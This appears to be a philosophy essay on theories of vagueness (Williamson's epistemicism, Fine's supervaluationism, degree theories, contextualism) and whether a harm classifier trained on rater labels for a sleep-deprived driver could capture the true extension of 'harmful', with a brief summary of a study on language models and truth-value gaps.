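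A classifier's yes can have a sharp meaning and still sometimes be false if we treat its departures from a simple rule as errors. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a network that matches a simple circuit for telling whether two shapes are the same on all but a few inputs. It is natural to say that the network misrepresents those shapes as the same, and this misrepresentation may help explain why it gives the wrong label. Suppose the driver's classifier matches the rule "output yes if she has been awake for at least 19 hours" except on oddities such as the 24-hour flight. We could say that its yes means *awake for at least 19 hours* and that the flight is an error. This depends on choosing that rule as the standard, since a more complicated rule would match the classifier perfectly and leave no errors. Even with the simple rule, the sharp property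 concerns hours awake, and a person who fully understood it could still ask whether the reply at 19 hours is harmful.

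## The view that "harmful" has a hidden sharp boundary

Epistemicists accept the conclusion of the line-drawing form of the sorites paradox. They hold that the driver's series has a last harmless minute, although nobody can find out which one it is. Their best-known defender is the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson. According to his *Précis of "Vagueness"* (1997), a vague sentence expresses something true or false even in a borderline case, but we cannot know which.

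If he is right, "harmful" has exactly one extension. Leaving aside the gap between messages and situations, the classifier's set *H* either is that extension or isn't. It is doubtful whether training could ever give us a reason to think it is.

Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, rejects the view and asks its defenders to explain why we should believe in the boundary, and why we can't find it or even form a clear idea of what finding it would involve.

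### The case for two truth values

Epistemicism keeps classical logic and rejects the sorites premise that one more minute never matters. Williamson thinks the simplicity and past success of classical logic give his view an initial advantage over its rivals.

He also argues that we contradict ourselves if we deny bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, sets out the two principles about truth behind the argument. For the driver it goes like this:

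1. "The reply is harmful" is true if and only if the reply is harmful.
2. "The reply is harmful" is false if and only if the reply is not harmful.
3. Suppose that at 19 hours the sentence is neither true nor false.
4. Since the sentence is not true, the reply is not harmful.
5. Since the sentence is not false, it is not the case that the reply is not harmful.

The last two lines contradict each other, so the supposition has to go.

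Wright points out that someone who believes in truth-value gaps can reject line 4. On that view, if a sentence lacks a truth value, it is false to say that the sentence is true. The first half of line 1 can then be false while the second half has no truth value, because line 1 guarantees only that if either half is true, so is the other.

Wright himself doesn't believe in the gaps. If being borderline ruled out both verdicts, all 100 raters would be mistaken at 19 hours. He thinks it is essential to vagueness that competent judges may permissibly disagree about a borderline case, so he takes the question to be open and compatible with either verdict. An epistemicist has to say that exactly 50 of the raters are wrong at 19 hours, though she can add that they aren't to blame for an error they had no way to avoid.

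Dorr notes that a shorter argument doesn't mention truth. A borderline reply is either harmful or not harmful. We don't know that it is, and we don't know that it isn't, so there is something we don't know. A critic who rejects this conclusion has to question a law of classical logic or claim to know whether the reply is harmful.

Roy Sorensen, another leading epistemicist, defends a sharp boundary by shrinking the steps in a sorites argument. His example, which Wright discusses, is about short men, but the same reasoning applies to the driver. An argument with steps of 12 hours has a false premise, because the reply is harmless after 12 hours awake and harmful after 24. If an argument with steps of *n* minutes has a false premise, then surely one with steps of *n* − 1 minutes does too. Repeating this gets us down to steps of one minute, so some single minute makes a harmless reply harmful.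 Anyone who rejects the general claim about *n* seems to accept an exact smallest step that can make a difference, which is another sharp boundary. Wright replies that we can deny that "harmful" has a sharp boundary without claiming that some steps are always too small to matter, and Sorensen's argument works only against people who claim that.

Williamson also imagines speakers who know everything relevant. In Dorr's simplified version, we tell 100 such raters, all cooperative, to say "yes" if and only if the reply is harmful. If they all follow the instruction, all or none of them say yes, so at some minute the share who say yes jumps from 0% to 100%. Dorr objects that in a borderline case it is unsettled whether a rater who says yes has followed the instruction, so we have no reason to expect the raters to agree. The thought experiment seems to support a sharp boundary only if we already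 believe that there is a fact about whether a borderline reply is harmful.

### Use and the statistics of assent

Williamson's answer is that people's use of a word puts its boundary at one minute and not at the next. He assumes, at least for the sake of argument, that meaning supervenes on use, so that a word's meaning could not have been different unless people had used it differently. He doesn't claim to know how use fixes the boundary. *The End of Vagueness* (Kerr and Scharp, 2022) quotes passages from his 1994 book *Vagueness* in which he denies that there is any algorithm for calculating meaning from use, and allows that the dependence may be "unsurveyably chaotic".

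Williamson also denies that a statement is true exactly when most people, or all people, assent to it. The driver's classifier was trained on majority labels, so it changes its verdict at 19 hours, where the majority changes. On Williamson's view, the majority's change of verdict does not make harm begin there.

Suppose the hidden boundary is at 17 hours and 50 minutes. About 31% of raters would call the reply harmful at that point, so about 69% would be wrong. Williamson's example of "thin" suggests how so many competent speakers could be mistaken. People may generally look thinner than they are, and everyone may misjudge how common various sizes are. Raters could similarly underestimate what a night without sleep does to a driver's reactions. A classifier that fitted their labels perfectly would reproduce the error, giving the wrong verdict on all 70 messages from 17 hours and 50 minutes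 to 18 hours and 59 minutes.

Williamson objects to correcting for this by asking what raters would say if they had perfect information. He argues that all the measurements and statistics would overwhelm ordinary speakers. An ideal speaker might do better, but only because she might already know who is thin.

More labels would only locate the majority's crossing point more precisely. The engineers could also move the threshold. In this example, a threshold of 0.314 would put the cut-off at the right minute, and *H* would then match the extension of "harmful" across the whole series. But an engineer who chose 0.314 would be right by luck and would have no way to know that she was right.

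On Williamson's view, raters can understand "harmful" without knowing exactly where its boundary is. He thinks that understanding a word means having been fully inducted into a practice that determines its meaning, which doesn't require knowing every boundary the practice sets. That seems reasonable, since most people who understand "kilogram" could not say how the unit is defined.

### Margins for error

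Williamson explains our ignorance of the boundary with margins for error. Suppose a woman glances at a car park and judges that it holds more than 200 cars. If it holds 400, she knows she is right. If it holds 201, she is right by luck, since she would have made the same judgement about 199. His general principle is that a person knows something only if it is also true in every sufficiently similar situation.

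As Dorr points out, no principle of this form can explain why we are ignorant of necessary truths. If it is true that 100 grains can make a heap, it is true in every situation, including all similar ones. The same seems to apply to harm. Once we fully specify the driver's condition and all the risks, it is hard to see how the reply could be harmful in one situation and harmless in another.

Williamson therefore lets the meaning of the word vary. His *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri* distinguishes two ways in which "Jack is bald" could have been false. Jack could have had more hair, or his scalp could have been the same while people used "bald" slightly differently, so that the sentence expressed a slightly more demanding claim. Ignorance due to vagueness comes from close cases of the second kind.

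With the boundary still at 17 hours and 50 minutes, a rater who calls the reply harmful at 17 hours and 55 minutes is right. But if people had used "harmful" a little more sparingly, the boundary might have been at 18 hours, and the same judgement in the same words would have been false. She couldn't have noticed the difference, so she doesn't know that the reply is harmful. At 24 hours she does know, because no slight change in use would have made her wrong.

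Small changes in use could easily move a boundary by minutes. If the majority did fix the meaning of "harmful", a single rater changing their mind at 19 hours would lower the rater share from 50% to 49% and shift the fitted curve by about three and a half minutes.

Dorr asks whether we lack any mechanism for forming beliefs that would avoid error in these nearby situations. A classifier would protect us from error only if its cut-off started at the boundary and moved in step with it. The cut-off would move, because if people had used "harmful" a little differently, the raters would have chosen different labels and the classifier would have been trained on those. But in the example the cut-off is 70 minutes later than the boundary, and if both moved by ten minutes, they would still be 70 minutes apart. So margins for error don't by themselves rule out learning the boundary from a machine.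 To rule that out, Williamson also needs the claim that nobody knows how use determines meaning.

### Ties between "harmful" and "harmless"

Suppose people's use of "harmful" supports applying the word to the reply at 19 hours exactly as much as it supports withholding it. Williamson's rule for such ties is that the word does not apply. He takes truth to be primary, so a sentence is false whenever use does not make it true. The driver's classifier breaks ties the other way, because it outputs yes at a score of exactly 0.5, though Williamson would not equate a tie in use with an even split among raters.

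The rule leads to a contradiction if "harmless" means "not harmful". Use doesn't favour "harmless" at 19 hours either, so by the same reasoning the reply is not harmless. The reply is then neither harmful nor not harmful.

Weatherson (2003), in *Epistemicism, Parasites, and Vague Names*, examines a similar objection by John Burgess about a patch of colour on the border between red and orange. The rule makes the patch neither red nor orange. Weatherson sees no contradiction there, since an epistemicist can accept that some colours lie strictly between the two. "Red" and "not red" are a harder pair, but he suggests applying the rule only to simple sentences. "The patch is red" is then false, so its negation, "the patch is not red", is true.

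An epistemicist can therefore consistently describe the driver's case in two ways, depending on what "harmless" means. If it is short for "not harmful", the reply at 19 hours is harmless. If it means something stronger, such as "carrying no appreciable risk", the reply may be neither harmful nor harmless, like a colour between red and orange.

The rule still depends on which word we treat as basic. Suppose a company's raters choose between "safe" and "not safe", where "not safe" means exactly what "harmful" means. If use is tied at 19 hours, treating "safe" as basic makes the reply not safe, and therefore harmful, while treating "harmful" as basic makes it not harmful. An epistemicist could answer that treating one word as basic is itself part of use, so the tie was never perfect. But she then needs an account of how much this counts, which the rule doesn't provide.

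Kerr and Scharp read the rule as covering every case that use leaves unsettled, not just perfect ties. Weatherson describes it similarly, as a "parasitic" strategy. The epistemicist waits for an opponent to explain when vague sentences are true, accepts that explanation, and counts every other sentence as false. On this reading, the boundary of "harmful" is at the top of the borderline region, at the first minute when use makes the word clearly apply, which might be at 21 hours or 22. But the point where clear cases begin is also vague, a complication that Weatherson mentions and sets aside.

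He also gives an example that restricting the rule to simple sentences doesn't solve. It is vague which atoms at the edge of Kilimanjaro belong to the mountain, so for any exact mass, our use of words doesn't make it true that Kilimanjaro has that mass. The rule therefore makes every such sentence false. But the mountain has some mass, so one of the sentences must be true. Dorr mentions another case, which he credits to Robert Brandom, involving *i* and −*i*, the two square roots of −1. Mathematicians could have used −*i* equally well for everything they do with *i*, and a default to falsehood doesn't explain why the symbol refers to one and not the other.

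Williamson can give up the rule and keep the rest of his theory, but he would then be claiming that use settles evenly balanced cases without explaining how.

### Learning the boundary from data

Kerr and Scharp, who aren't epistemicists, argue that recent technology threatens the view. Companies such as Google and Facebook record enormous amounts of what people say and do, and machine learning can process the records. If our use of words determines their boundaries, perhaps we can now work out where those boundaries are.

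They take Williamson to mean that finding the boundary is technologically impossible, as travel to another solar system is for us. What is technologically impossible now can become possible later. They cite a passage in which he allows that beings with greater cognitive powers than we can imagine might know whether a borderline person is thin. The passage is more neutral than they suggest, because he adds that he has no special reason to say such beings would know, and that the abilities of creatures outside the speech community are irrelevant. Still, if people can find a boundary by using computers, those people belong to the speech community.

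On their reading, he gives four reasons why we cannot know the boundary:

1. We don't know the overall pattern of a word's use.
2. The pattern is slightly different in situations that could easily have been actual.
3. We don't know how the pattern determines a meaning.
4. The pattern may include mistakes, and we have no good way to separate them from correct uses.

Kerr and Scharp think that mass data collection deals with the first reason and linguistics deals with the other three. Williamson assumes that a very wide range of uses helps fix a word's meaning. According to Kerr and Scharp, linguists rely on much narrower evidence, mainly speakers' judgements about which sentences entail, contradict or mean the same as others. For example, "he buttered the bread in the kitchen at midnight" entails "he buttered the bread in the kitchen", and Donald Davidson's theory of action sentences became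 influential partly because it explains this entailment.

If that is the relevant evidence, linguists already know how meaning depends on use, because their theories specify it. Calling some windows doors is a mistake, but it doesn't affect the meaning of "window" as long as people accept the right entailments. Slight changes in use don't affect meaning either. For the meaning to change, the difference in use would have to be as large as a community whose members accept "Heather broke the window" but may reject "the window broke". Kerr and Scharp add that epistemicism is false if technology could make even one word slightly less vague.

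The weak point of this view is that judgements about entailment and synonymy don't locate a cut-off. Speakers agree that a harmful reply is not harmless, and that if a reply is harmful when someone has been awake for 18 hours, it is also harmful at 20 hours, everything else being equal. A boundary at 18 hours is consistent with both judgements, and so is one at 19 hours and 12 minutes.

Kerr and Scharp consider an objection along these lines and reply that semantic theories such as Davidson's do assign words determinate extensions. But a theory can assign an extension without specifying where it ends. A Davidson-style clause might state that "harmful" applies to a thing if and only if that thing is harmful, which would be correct wherever the boundary was. Kerr and Scharp also suggest that a theory might assign "lavender" a set *M*, so that anyone who saw that a wall belonged to *M* could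 conclude that it was lavender. This would locate the boundary if the theory specified *M* by wavelengths of light, but judgements about entailment give no reason to choose one range of wavelengths over a slightly wider one.

Speakers can also accept that two words are synonyms without being able to tell whether their extensions match exactly. Williamson's example is "furze" and "gorse", two names for the same shrub, which he assumes are synonyms. One of the words could easily have been used slightly more liberally, so that it applied to slightly earlier plants in the shrub's evolution, and speakers cannot tell whether it is in fact used that way.

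Kerr and Scharp's best reply is probably to widen the evidence. They sometimes include "patterns of classification" along with entailments, and such patterns are clearly some evidence of where "harmful" applies. But this brings back the other difficulties, because classifications include mistakes and small changes in them can move the apparent boundary. Kerr and Scharp say that a pattern can survive changes in individual uses, as a ship survives the replacement of some planks. If the rater share at 19 hours fell from 50% to 40% and the curve kept its shape, the majority's crossing point would move by about 36 minutes. If this is still the same pattern, we can't use the pattern alone to locate the boundary within those 36 minutes.

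By contrast, Domosławski (2022) argues in a doctoral thesis that tiny changes in use shift meaning, because large changes do and any large change is made up of small ones. This shows only that some of the small changes shift meaning, not that each of them does. Kerr and Scharp could reply that the ones that do are all far from our actual use, but they would need a reason to think so.

### The "Ultimate Dictionary" and the orchid

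Kerr and Scharp imagine a phone app called the "Ultimate Dictionary" to make discovering boundaries seem possible. A user points her phone at a wall and asks whether it is mauve. The app uses the lighting and the conversation to answer that the wall is lavender. It might work by processing language, by classifying examples, or by constructing semantic theories from data, as existing programs have inferred equations of motion from the movements of objects. Kerr and Scharp stress that no such app exists, but they think one is likely in the near future and that epistemicists must explain why it is impossible.

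They point out that if a classifier is right about 95% of cat photographs and people are right about 90%, we can learn from it that a picture contains a cat, and therefore that the phrase "photo with a cat" applies to it. But to measure the 95%, somebody must already know which photographs contain cats. We have no such answers for borderline walls or borderline replies. Three versions of the driver's classifier, with cut-offs at 18, 19 and 20 hours, could all be right about every clear case. Scoring them against the raters' judgments would show which one best predicts those judgments, but on Williamson's view that is a different question from which cut-off is correct.

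Kerr and Scharp could answer that we often trust instruments where we can't check them. If a thermometer matches our judgments about hot and cold baths, we can use it to settle which of two lukewarm baths is warmer. That is true of thermometers, but we trust them because different kinds give the same readings in the middle of the range and physics explains why. The three classifiers in the example agree about all the clear cases but disagree about the cases in between, and we have no theory for deciding which to believe.

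Kerr and Scharp also give a more realistic example, which has two cases. In the first, experts know the genetics and biochemistry of an unclassified plant but not all the facts about how people use "orchid". The plant is in fact an orchid, and an algorithm trained on experts' classifications identifies it as one. Kerr and Scharp conclude that "orchid" has become less vague. In the second case, everyone knows the relevant facts about use, but nobody has tested the plant's genes. A test then shows that it is an orchid. They regard this as ordinary science, which leaves the word as vague as before.

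The first case depends on the stipulation that the plant is an orchid. That is easy to grant because orchids are a biological family, and their shared ancestry can make a label wrong whatever botanists think. Kerr and Scharp rely on something like this when they say that if a botanist had refused to call an orchid an orchid, she would have been mistaken, and so would an algorithm trained on her labels. It is unclear what could make a label wrong in the same way for the reply at 19 hours, since raters can agree on every risk and still disagree about harm. Harm may have a hidden nature too, but the orchid example is no evidence that it does.

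Kerr and Scharp expect people to trust such an app only if it can explain its answers. They suggest SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature of an input contributed to a particular output. SHAP might show, for a richer version of the driver's classifier, that hours awake contributed more than distance or time of day. That would explain why the score passed 0.5, but not why harm should begin at that score.

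Trust in the app could also change the boundary it was built to find. If everyone deferred to its classifications of "mauve", people would use the word differently, and the word might eventually acquire the app's boundary. The app's classifications would then be correct for the new use, even though it had never found the old boundary.

### Technological epistemicism and several kinds of vagueness

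Kerr and Scharp write that a committed epistemicist could conclude that vagueness is coming to an end if the boundaries of vague words have become knowable. They prefer to say that vagueness remains but can decrease. On the view they call technological epistemicism, vague words have sharp boundaries and vagueness is our ignorance of them, but better data and methods can reduce that ignorance. Those who hold the strongest form of the view predict that we or beings like us will eventually remove every borderline case. Kerr and Scharp don't claim to know whether that is true.

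They find it most plausible that there are several kinds of vagueness. They describe four things, the first of which is known to be red. The second is also red, but we don't know it yet because we lack information about our own use of the word. For the third, our use of "red" doesn't settle whether it is red, although we could have used the word in a way that did. For the fourth, the world itself is indeterminate. The last three are different kinds of borderline case, and a single word could have all of them. They don't argue for this view, and nothing else in their paper depends on it.

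On this view, better data might show that the reply at 20 hours was harmful all along, but that our practice left the question open at 19 hours. The borderline region would shrink but not disappear. So even Kerr and Scharp, who are optimistic about data, may have to deny that any classifier's sharp set is *the* extension of "harmful". A sharp set could be the extension only if every borderline case of "harmful" were a matter of ignorance, and their preferred view gives no reason to expect this.

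### Watson's scattered boundary

Most epistemicists, including Williamson and Sorensen, accept that their view conflicts with the intuition that tiny changes never matter. Watson (2026), in *Vagueness: Two Myths*, argues that it need not conflict. He thinks our intuitions come from experience and imagination, in which we picture a man growing by "just a little bit" rather than by exactly one centimetre. These intuitions support at most a generic claim, such as that speeds a tiny bit different from a fast one are fast. Like "dogs bark", this claim allows exceptions, but a sorites argument needs a premise without any. An epistemicist can therefore accept the generic version of tolerance and reject only the strict one. Watson's account seems to explain much of tolerance's appeal, though people also find the strict version hard to deny when they consider a definite unit such as a minute.

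Watson also denies that epistemicists need a single boundary. He describes wallpaper that fades from black to white, printed by a machine that uses only black and white dots. Every point is black or white, but no line on the wall divides the black points from the white ones. He thinks vague words work like this because our use of them in borderline cases is chaotic. On this view, every case is either harmful or not harmful, but the two kinds are mixed together.

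To explain what settles each case, Watson imagines a jury of ideally competent speakers who hear all the details. A statement is false if they reach a consensus that it is false, and true otherwise. If the jury is divided at 19 hours, this rule makes "the reply is harmful" true, whereas Williamson's rule makes it false at a tie. Watson's rule would also make "the reply is harmless" true, so he too may need to restrict his rule to simple sentences.

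Scattering doesn't remove every sharp change from the driver's series. The series is finite, so it still has a first harmful reply. Watson's account works best for continuous quantities, but he could answer, as Teller might, that each message stands for many situations.

It is harder to accept that a reply could be harmful after 18 hours and 50 minutes awake and harmless after 18 hours and 55, with everything else equal. Watson makes this sort of reversal plausible for "bald" partly by noting that the arrangement of the hair matters as well as the amount, but in the driver's series only the time awake varies. He also relies on speakers being inconsistent about borderline cases, but their inconsistent answers could just as well be errors about a single boundary, or evidence that there isn't one.

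If Watson is right, no threshold gives the driver's classifier the extension of "harmful", because a score that always rises with *n* produces only one cut-off. A classifier that matched the scattered extension would have to switch between yes and no many times in the range of, say, 17 to 21 hours. Engineers would almost certainly treat the switches as noise and try to remove them.

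## The views that "harmful" has no single sharp boundary

Epistemicists think our use of "harmful" settles every case, including the borderline ones, while most of their opponents think it settles only the clear cases. Supervaluationists say that "the reply is harmful" is neither true nor false at 19 hours. Degree theorists say it is partly true, and contextualists say its truth depends on who is judging and why. How well the driver's classifier does depends on which view is correct.

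### Admissible ways of making "harmful" precise

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. He invents a predicate of numbers, "nice", with two rules: a number greater than 15 is nice, and a number less than 13 is not. Neither rule covers 13, 14 or 15, but anyone could add a rule that does without breaking the existing ones. *Vagueness, response dependence and rule following* (2005) tentatively traces this picture of vagueness to the logician Gottlob Frege, and points out that supervaluationism presupposes it.

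A precisification of "harmful" supplies the missing rules. An admissible precisification must respect the logical links that Fine calls penumbral connections, which hold even among borderline cases. Some links involve a single predicate. If Herbert, a borderline case of "bald", counts as bald, so does a man with fewer hairs. Likewise, if the reply is harmful at 19 hours, it is harmful at 20. Other links connect different predicates. A blob on the border between pink and red may count as pink or as red, but not as both.

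The driver's classifier preserves the link between 19 and 20 hours, but links between predicates are easier to break. Suppose the company trains another classifier on different labels to detect safe replies, and it outputs yes for anyone awake for less than 20 hours. Either line would be permissible alone. But at 19 hours and 30 minutes both classifiers output yes, although no reply can be both harmful and safe. So whether *H* is admissible depends partly on where the company draws its other lines. Fine compares language to a balloon, in which each part pulls the others into shape as it expands.

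Suppose the admissible cut-offs are exactly the whole minutes from 16 to 22 hours, which gives 361 admissible precisifications. Under supervaluationism, a sentence is true if it is true on all 361, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

| Sentence | Precisifications that make it true | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The reply is harmful at 19 hours. | 181 | neither |
| If the reply is harmful at 19 hours, it is harmful at 20. | 361 | true |
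| Some minute is the last harmless one. | 361 | true |
| The last harmless minute is 18 hours and 59 minutes. | 1 | neither |
| One more minute never makes a harmless reply harmful. | 0 | false |

Every precisification has a last harmless minute, so it is true that there is one. But the minute differs between precisifications, so it is not true of any particular minute that harm begins right after it. The sorites argument fails because its second premise is false. Fine suspects that we find the premise tempting partly because any minute we might offer as a counterexample seems arbitrary. He points out that this has nothing to do with vagueness as such, since it would seem just as arbitrary to name the straw that breaks a camel's back.

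The classifier with its cut-off at 19 hours picks out one of the 361 precisifications, so *H* is admissible. "Harmful" has exactly one extension on every precisification, so a supervaluationist accepts that it has exactly one. But "*H* is the extension of 'harmful'" is true on only one precisification, so it is neither true nor false. It is true that the classifier makes at most 180 errors in the series, since no admissible cut-off is more than 180 minutes from its own, but the claim that it makes no errors is neither true nor false.

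Fine also thinks that the possible ways of making a word more precise are part of its meaning, and that people who understand the word understand them. If so, *H* leaves out part of the meaning of "harmful", because the set doesn't show that 18 hours would have been an equally good cut-off. The score captures more of the meaning, because raising the threshold from about 0.12 to about 0.88 moves the cut-off through the whole range from 16 hours to 22. But the curve doesn't mark those two scores as the limits of what the word permits.

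This account is more favorable than some others to a company that announces a boundary at 19 hours. Fine distinguishes extending a meaning, which preserves every existing truth, from changing it. The announcement contradicts nothing that was true before, and a language can remain the same language through many such decisions. But 19 hours was not the boundary of "harmful" until the company decided that it would be.

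### Truth without a true instance

A supervaluationist asserts that there is a last harmless minute but adds that there isn't really a sharp threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worry about her honesty, since the second claim seems to take back the first.

Fine compares vagueness with ambiguity. Suppose John went to a river bank and not to a financial one. "John went to the bank" is then true on one reading and false on the other. "Either John went to the bank or he didn't" is true on both, as long as we read "bank" the same way throughout. We can therefore accept the whole sentence without accepting either half. Critics reply that we should choose a reading before we apply any logic. The philosopher Michael Tye argued that an ambiguous sentence has no truth value until we disambiguate it. Fine answers that we understand vagueness differently. He compares ambiguity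 to several pictures on top of each other, and vagueness to one unfinished picture with notes in the margin for completing it.

Williamson's argument against truth-value gaps relies on the principle that "the reply is harmful" is true if and only if the reply is harmful. The argument is especially awkward for supervaluationists because they accept that the reply at 19 hours is either harmful or not harmful, so by the principle either "the reply is harmful" or "the reply is not harmful" must be true. Fine had already offered an answer, which distinguishes two kinds of truth. The first kind satisfies the principle and is exactly as vague as the sentence it applies to. The second is ordinary truth, which he defines as definitely having the first kind. Williamson's argument then establishes only that one of the two sentences has the first kind of truth, and it is unsettled which. This answer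 is consistent, but ordinary truth no longer obeys the principle, which many people would regard as the most obvious fact about truth.

Supervaluationism also departs from classical logic once the language contains words like "definitely", though it keeps all of classical logic otherwise. If "the reply is harmful" is true on every precisification, so is "the reply is definitely harmful", so the second sentence follows from the first. We would normally infer the conditional "if the reply is harmful, it is definitely harmful". But at 19 hours that conditional isn't true, because a precisification with its cut-off at 18 hours makes the reply harmful without making it definitely harmful.

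### Truth-value gaps in language models

In *Neither True nor False*, Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models recognise truth-value gaps. In one example, three of five patients improve after taking a drug, so neither "the patients improved" nor "the patients didn't improve" is true. The researchers wrote 100 such scenarios and gave them to seven open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters each, which could answer "true", "false" or "neither".

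With the simplest prompt, the models answered "neither" to both sentences in only 5% of scenarios on average, and no model did so in more than 15%. They called the negative sentence false 84% of the time. They made almost no mistakes about "all the patients improved" and "not all the patients improved", so errors about the facts don't explain these answers. Stating the rule for such sentences in the prompt had mixed effects. Yi-1.5's rate of answering "neither" to both sentences rose from 1% of scenarios to 56%, while Llama-3.1's rate of calling both false rose from 54% to 99%.

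These gaps don't come from vagueness. The models had the exact number of patients who had improved, and the gap has sharp boundaries because it covers every case between none of the patients and all of them. One theory that Nakshbandi and colleagues mention uses supervaluation, but with only two readings, "some of the patients" and "all the patients". The experiment is relevant to the driver's case only in that a model may not use a "neither" option even when it has one. The seven models are also small and fairly old, so larger current models might behave differently.

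### Scores as degrees of truth

On the fitted curve, the driver's classifier gives the reply a score of 0.6 at about 19 hours and 36 minutes. Degree theorists think sentences can have any truth value from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). Could the score be the degree to which "the reply is harmful" is true?

Degrees of truth would explain why the sorites argument is persuasive. Under one common rule, when Q is less true than P, "if P then Q" falls short of complete truth by the difference. The driver's score never changes by more than about 0.0028 in a minute, so every step from one minute to the next would be at least 0.997 true. But the shortfalls add up over 1,380 steps, and the conclusion that the reply is harmless at 24 hours is only 0.03 true.

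However, training gives us no reason to interpret the score this way. It brings the score close to the rater share, which is not obviously a degree of truth. The reply at 24 hours is clearly harmful, so "the reply is harmful" should be completely true, but the score is 0.97 because three raters disagreed. Engineers could also square every score and lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, which would change 0.6 to 0.36 but leave every verdict the same. The original score matches the raters better, but that makes it a better measure of agreement and not necessarily of truth.

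Another test is how degrees combine. Fuzzy logic's minimum rule gives "P and Q" the lower of the two values. For probabilities, we multiply the values if P and Q are independent. Suppose "the reply is harmful" has the value 0.6 and "the reply is curt" has the value 0.5. The last column of the table gives the share of raters who would accept both statements, if each rater is consistent.

| Conjunction | Minimum rule | Product rule | Raters who accept both halves |
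|---|---|---|---|
| harmful and harmful | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| harmful and not harmful | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 |
| harmful and curt | 0.5 | 0.3 | from 0.1 to 0.5 |

The product rule gives the wrong result when someone repeats a sentence, because a sentence isn't independent of itself. The minimum rule handles repetition correctly but makes a contradiction 0.4 true. The raters' answers follow neither rule, because the number who find the reply both harmful and curt depends on how much the two groups overlap, which can't be worked out from the values 0.6 and 0.5.

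Changing the rule wouldn't help. At 19 hours, "harmful" and "not harmful" both have the value 0.5, so any rule that uses only the values of the parts must give the same value to "harmful and harmful" and "harmful and not harmful". But "harmful and harmful" should be exactly as true as "harmful", and "harmful and not harmful" should be false. Fine uses the same argument against every theory on which a conjunction of half-true sentences always has the same value. In his example, a blob is on the border between pink and red and is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and small" is unsettled, but "the blob is pink and red" is false.

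A degree theorist might reply that contradictions about borderline cases aren't so bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which people were as willing to say that a borderline case both is and isn't an instance as to say that it is neither. That makes it easier to accept that "harmful and not harmful" is 0.4 true. It doesn't help much with an example from AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer readers' questions. If "*N* grains can make a heap" is half true, the minimum rule makes it about half true that *N* grains can make a heap and *N* + 1 grains can't. Similarly, it would be 0.34 true that the reply is harmful at 19 hours and not harmful at 20. But it seems plainly false that another hour awake could make the reply harmless.

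The rule for "or" has a similar problem. A rater who hesitates to call the reply harmful may readily say that it is either harmful or merely unwise. Fuzzy logic gives "P or Q" the higher of the two values, so the hedged claim is no truer than the truer of its two parts, and its truth value can't explain why she is more willing to assert it.

One can keep degrees and still respect penumbral connections by measuring the share of admissible precisifications on which a sentence is true. At 19 hours and 36 minutes, the reply is harmful on 217 of the 361 precisifications, or 60%. "Harmful and not harmful" gets 0, as it should, and so does "harmful at 19 hours and not harmful at 20". This measure happens to be close to the classifier's score in the middle of the range, but not at the ends. At 22 hours, the share is 100% and the score is 0.88. The measure also gives every cut-off equal weight, which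 nothing in the meaning of "harmful" seems to justify.

Fine also thinks it is unclear whether a scale of truth from 0 to 1 makes sense for words such as "chair" and "game", which depend on several dimensions, and "harmful" is such a word outside the simplified driver's series. With degrees of truth, there is also a sharp line at every value, such as the line between replies that are at least 0.6 true and all the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests the reply that a polygon with more sides is a better model of a circle, even though a circle has no straight sides. Degrees may be a good model of vagueness in the same way, but then 0.6 is a feature of the model, and "harmful" need not have any corresponding feature.

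### Boundaries that move with the context

Contextualists think that vague words such as "harmful" always have a boundary, but that it moves when we look for it, as the horizon moves when we walk toward it. When someone compares the replies at 18 hours and 59 minutes and at 19 hours, she is in a context in which either both are harmful or neither is. This is why, on their view, we never find a step at which the sorites argument fails.

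Diana Raffman gives a psychological explanation. Someone who goes through a series of colours from blue to green will at some point switch from "blue" to "green", and then keep to "green" for as long as she can. If she turns back, she calls some patches green that she called blue earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Raffman and two psychologists confirmed this effect, known as hysteresis, in an experiment. Similarly, a rater might call the reply harmless up to 20 hours as the hours increase, and harmful down to 18 hours as they decrease. She would give both answers at 19 hours without misusing the word.

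The driver's classifier shows no hysteresis, because it scores each message separately. A language model that judged the whole series in one conversation might show it, since its earlier answers would be part of its input. But then the set of messages that got a yes would depend on the order in which the model judged them.

Delia Graff Fara thinks the boundary depends on our interests. Most gardeners call dandelions weeds, but some farmers grow them for food and wine. Fara extends this to all vague words. On her view, "child" means having a degree of immaturity that is significant to the speaker. "Harmful" might then mean carrying a degree of risk that is significant to the person judging. Suppose a coach company must decide whether its employees may carry passengers, and a rural hospital must decide whether a surgeon may drive to an emergency. The boundary might be at 17 hours for the company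 and 21 for the hospital. If both use the driver's classifier, its label of "not harmful" at 18 hours is wrong for the company, and its label of "harmful" at 20 hours is wrong for the hospital.

Engineers could add the purpose to the input and train the classifier to use a different cut-off for each purpose, but each cut-off would stay fixed while people examined it. Anyone could find two messages a minute apart that got different verdicts for the same purpose. According to contextualists, comparing those messages creates a context in which "harmful" applies to both or to neither, so one of the verdicts is wrong in that context. However finely the engineers divide up the purposes, the classifier will still have a boundary that people can find, and contextualists think "harmful" never has one.

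Jason Stanley objects that we can prevent the meaning from shifting. In "Jack is tired now and Jill is too", the word "too" means we have to understand "tired" the same way for both people. We can use "too" the same way in a sorites argument: if the reply at 60 minutes is harmless, the reply at 61 minutes is too, and if that one is, the reply at 62 minutes is too, and so on. The argument is as puzzling as before, although the meaning of "harmless" cannot shift. Raffman (2005), in *How to understand contextualism about vagueness*, defends contextualism against Stanley. One possible defence is that vague words only resemble words such as "now" and "here", so their boundaries can move even when "too" keeps the meaning fixed. A contextualist who argues this still has to explain what makes the boundaries move.

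Sainsbury suggests also keeping the context stable by presenting the steps of the argument in random order. Neighbouring cases then rarely appear together, so the hearer feels little pressure to treat them alike. A company could get much the same effect by shuffling its messages before sending them to raters. Contextualism is a theory about what happens when people go through a sorites argument, so it seems to leave unsolved the arguments that nobody has gone through. It is better at explaining why we can't find the boundary of "harmful" than at explaining where the boundary is when nobody is looking for it. Its defenders combine it with many different theories of vagueness, and they need one of those theories to determine whether a classifier's set matches the word's extension within a single context.

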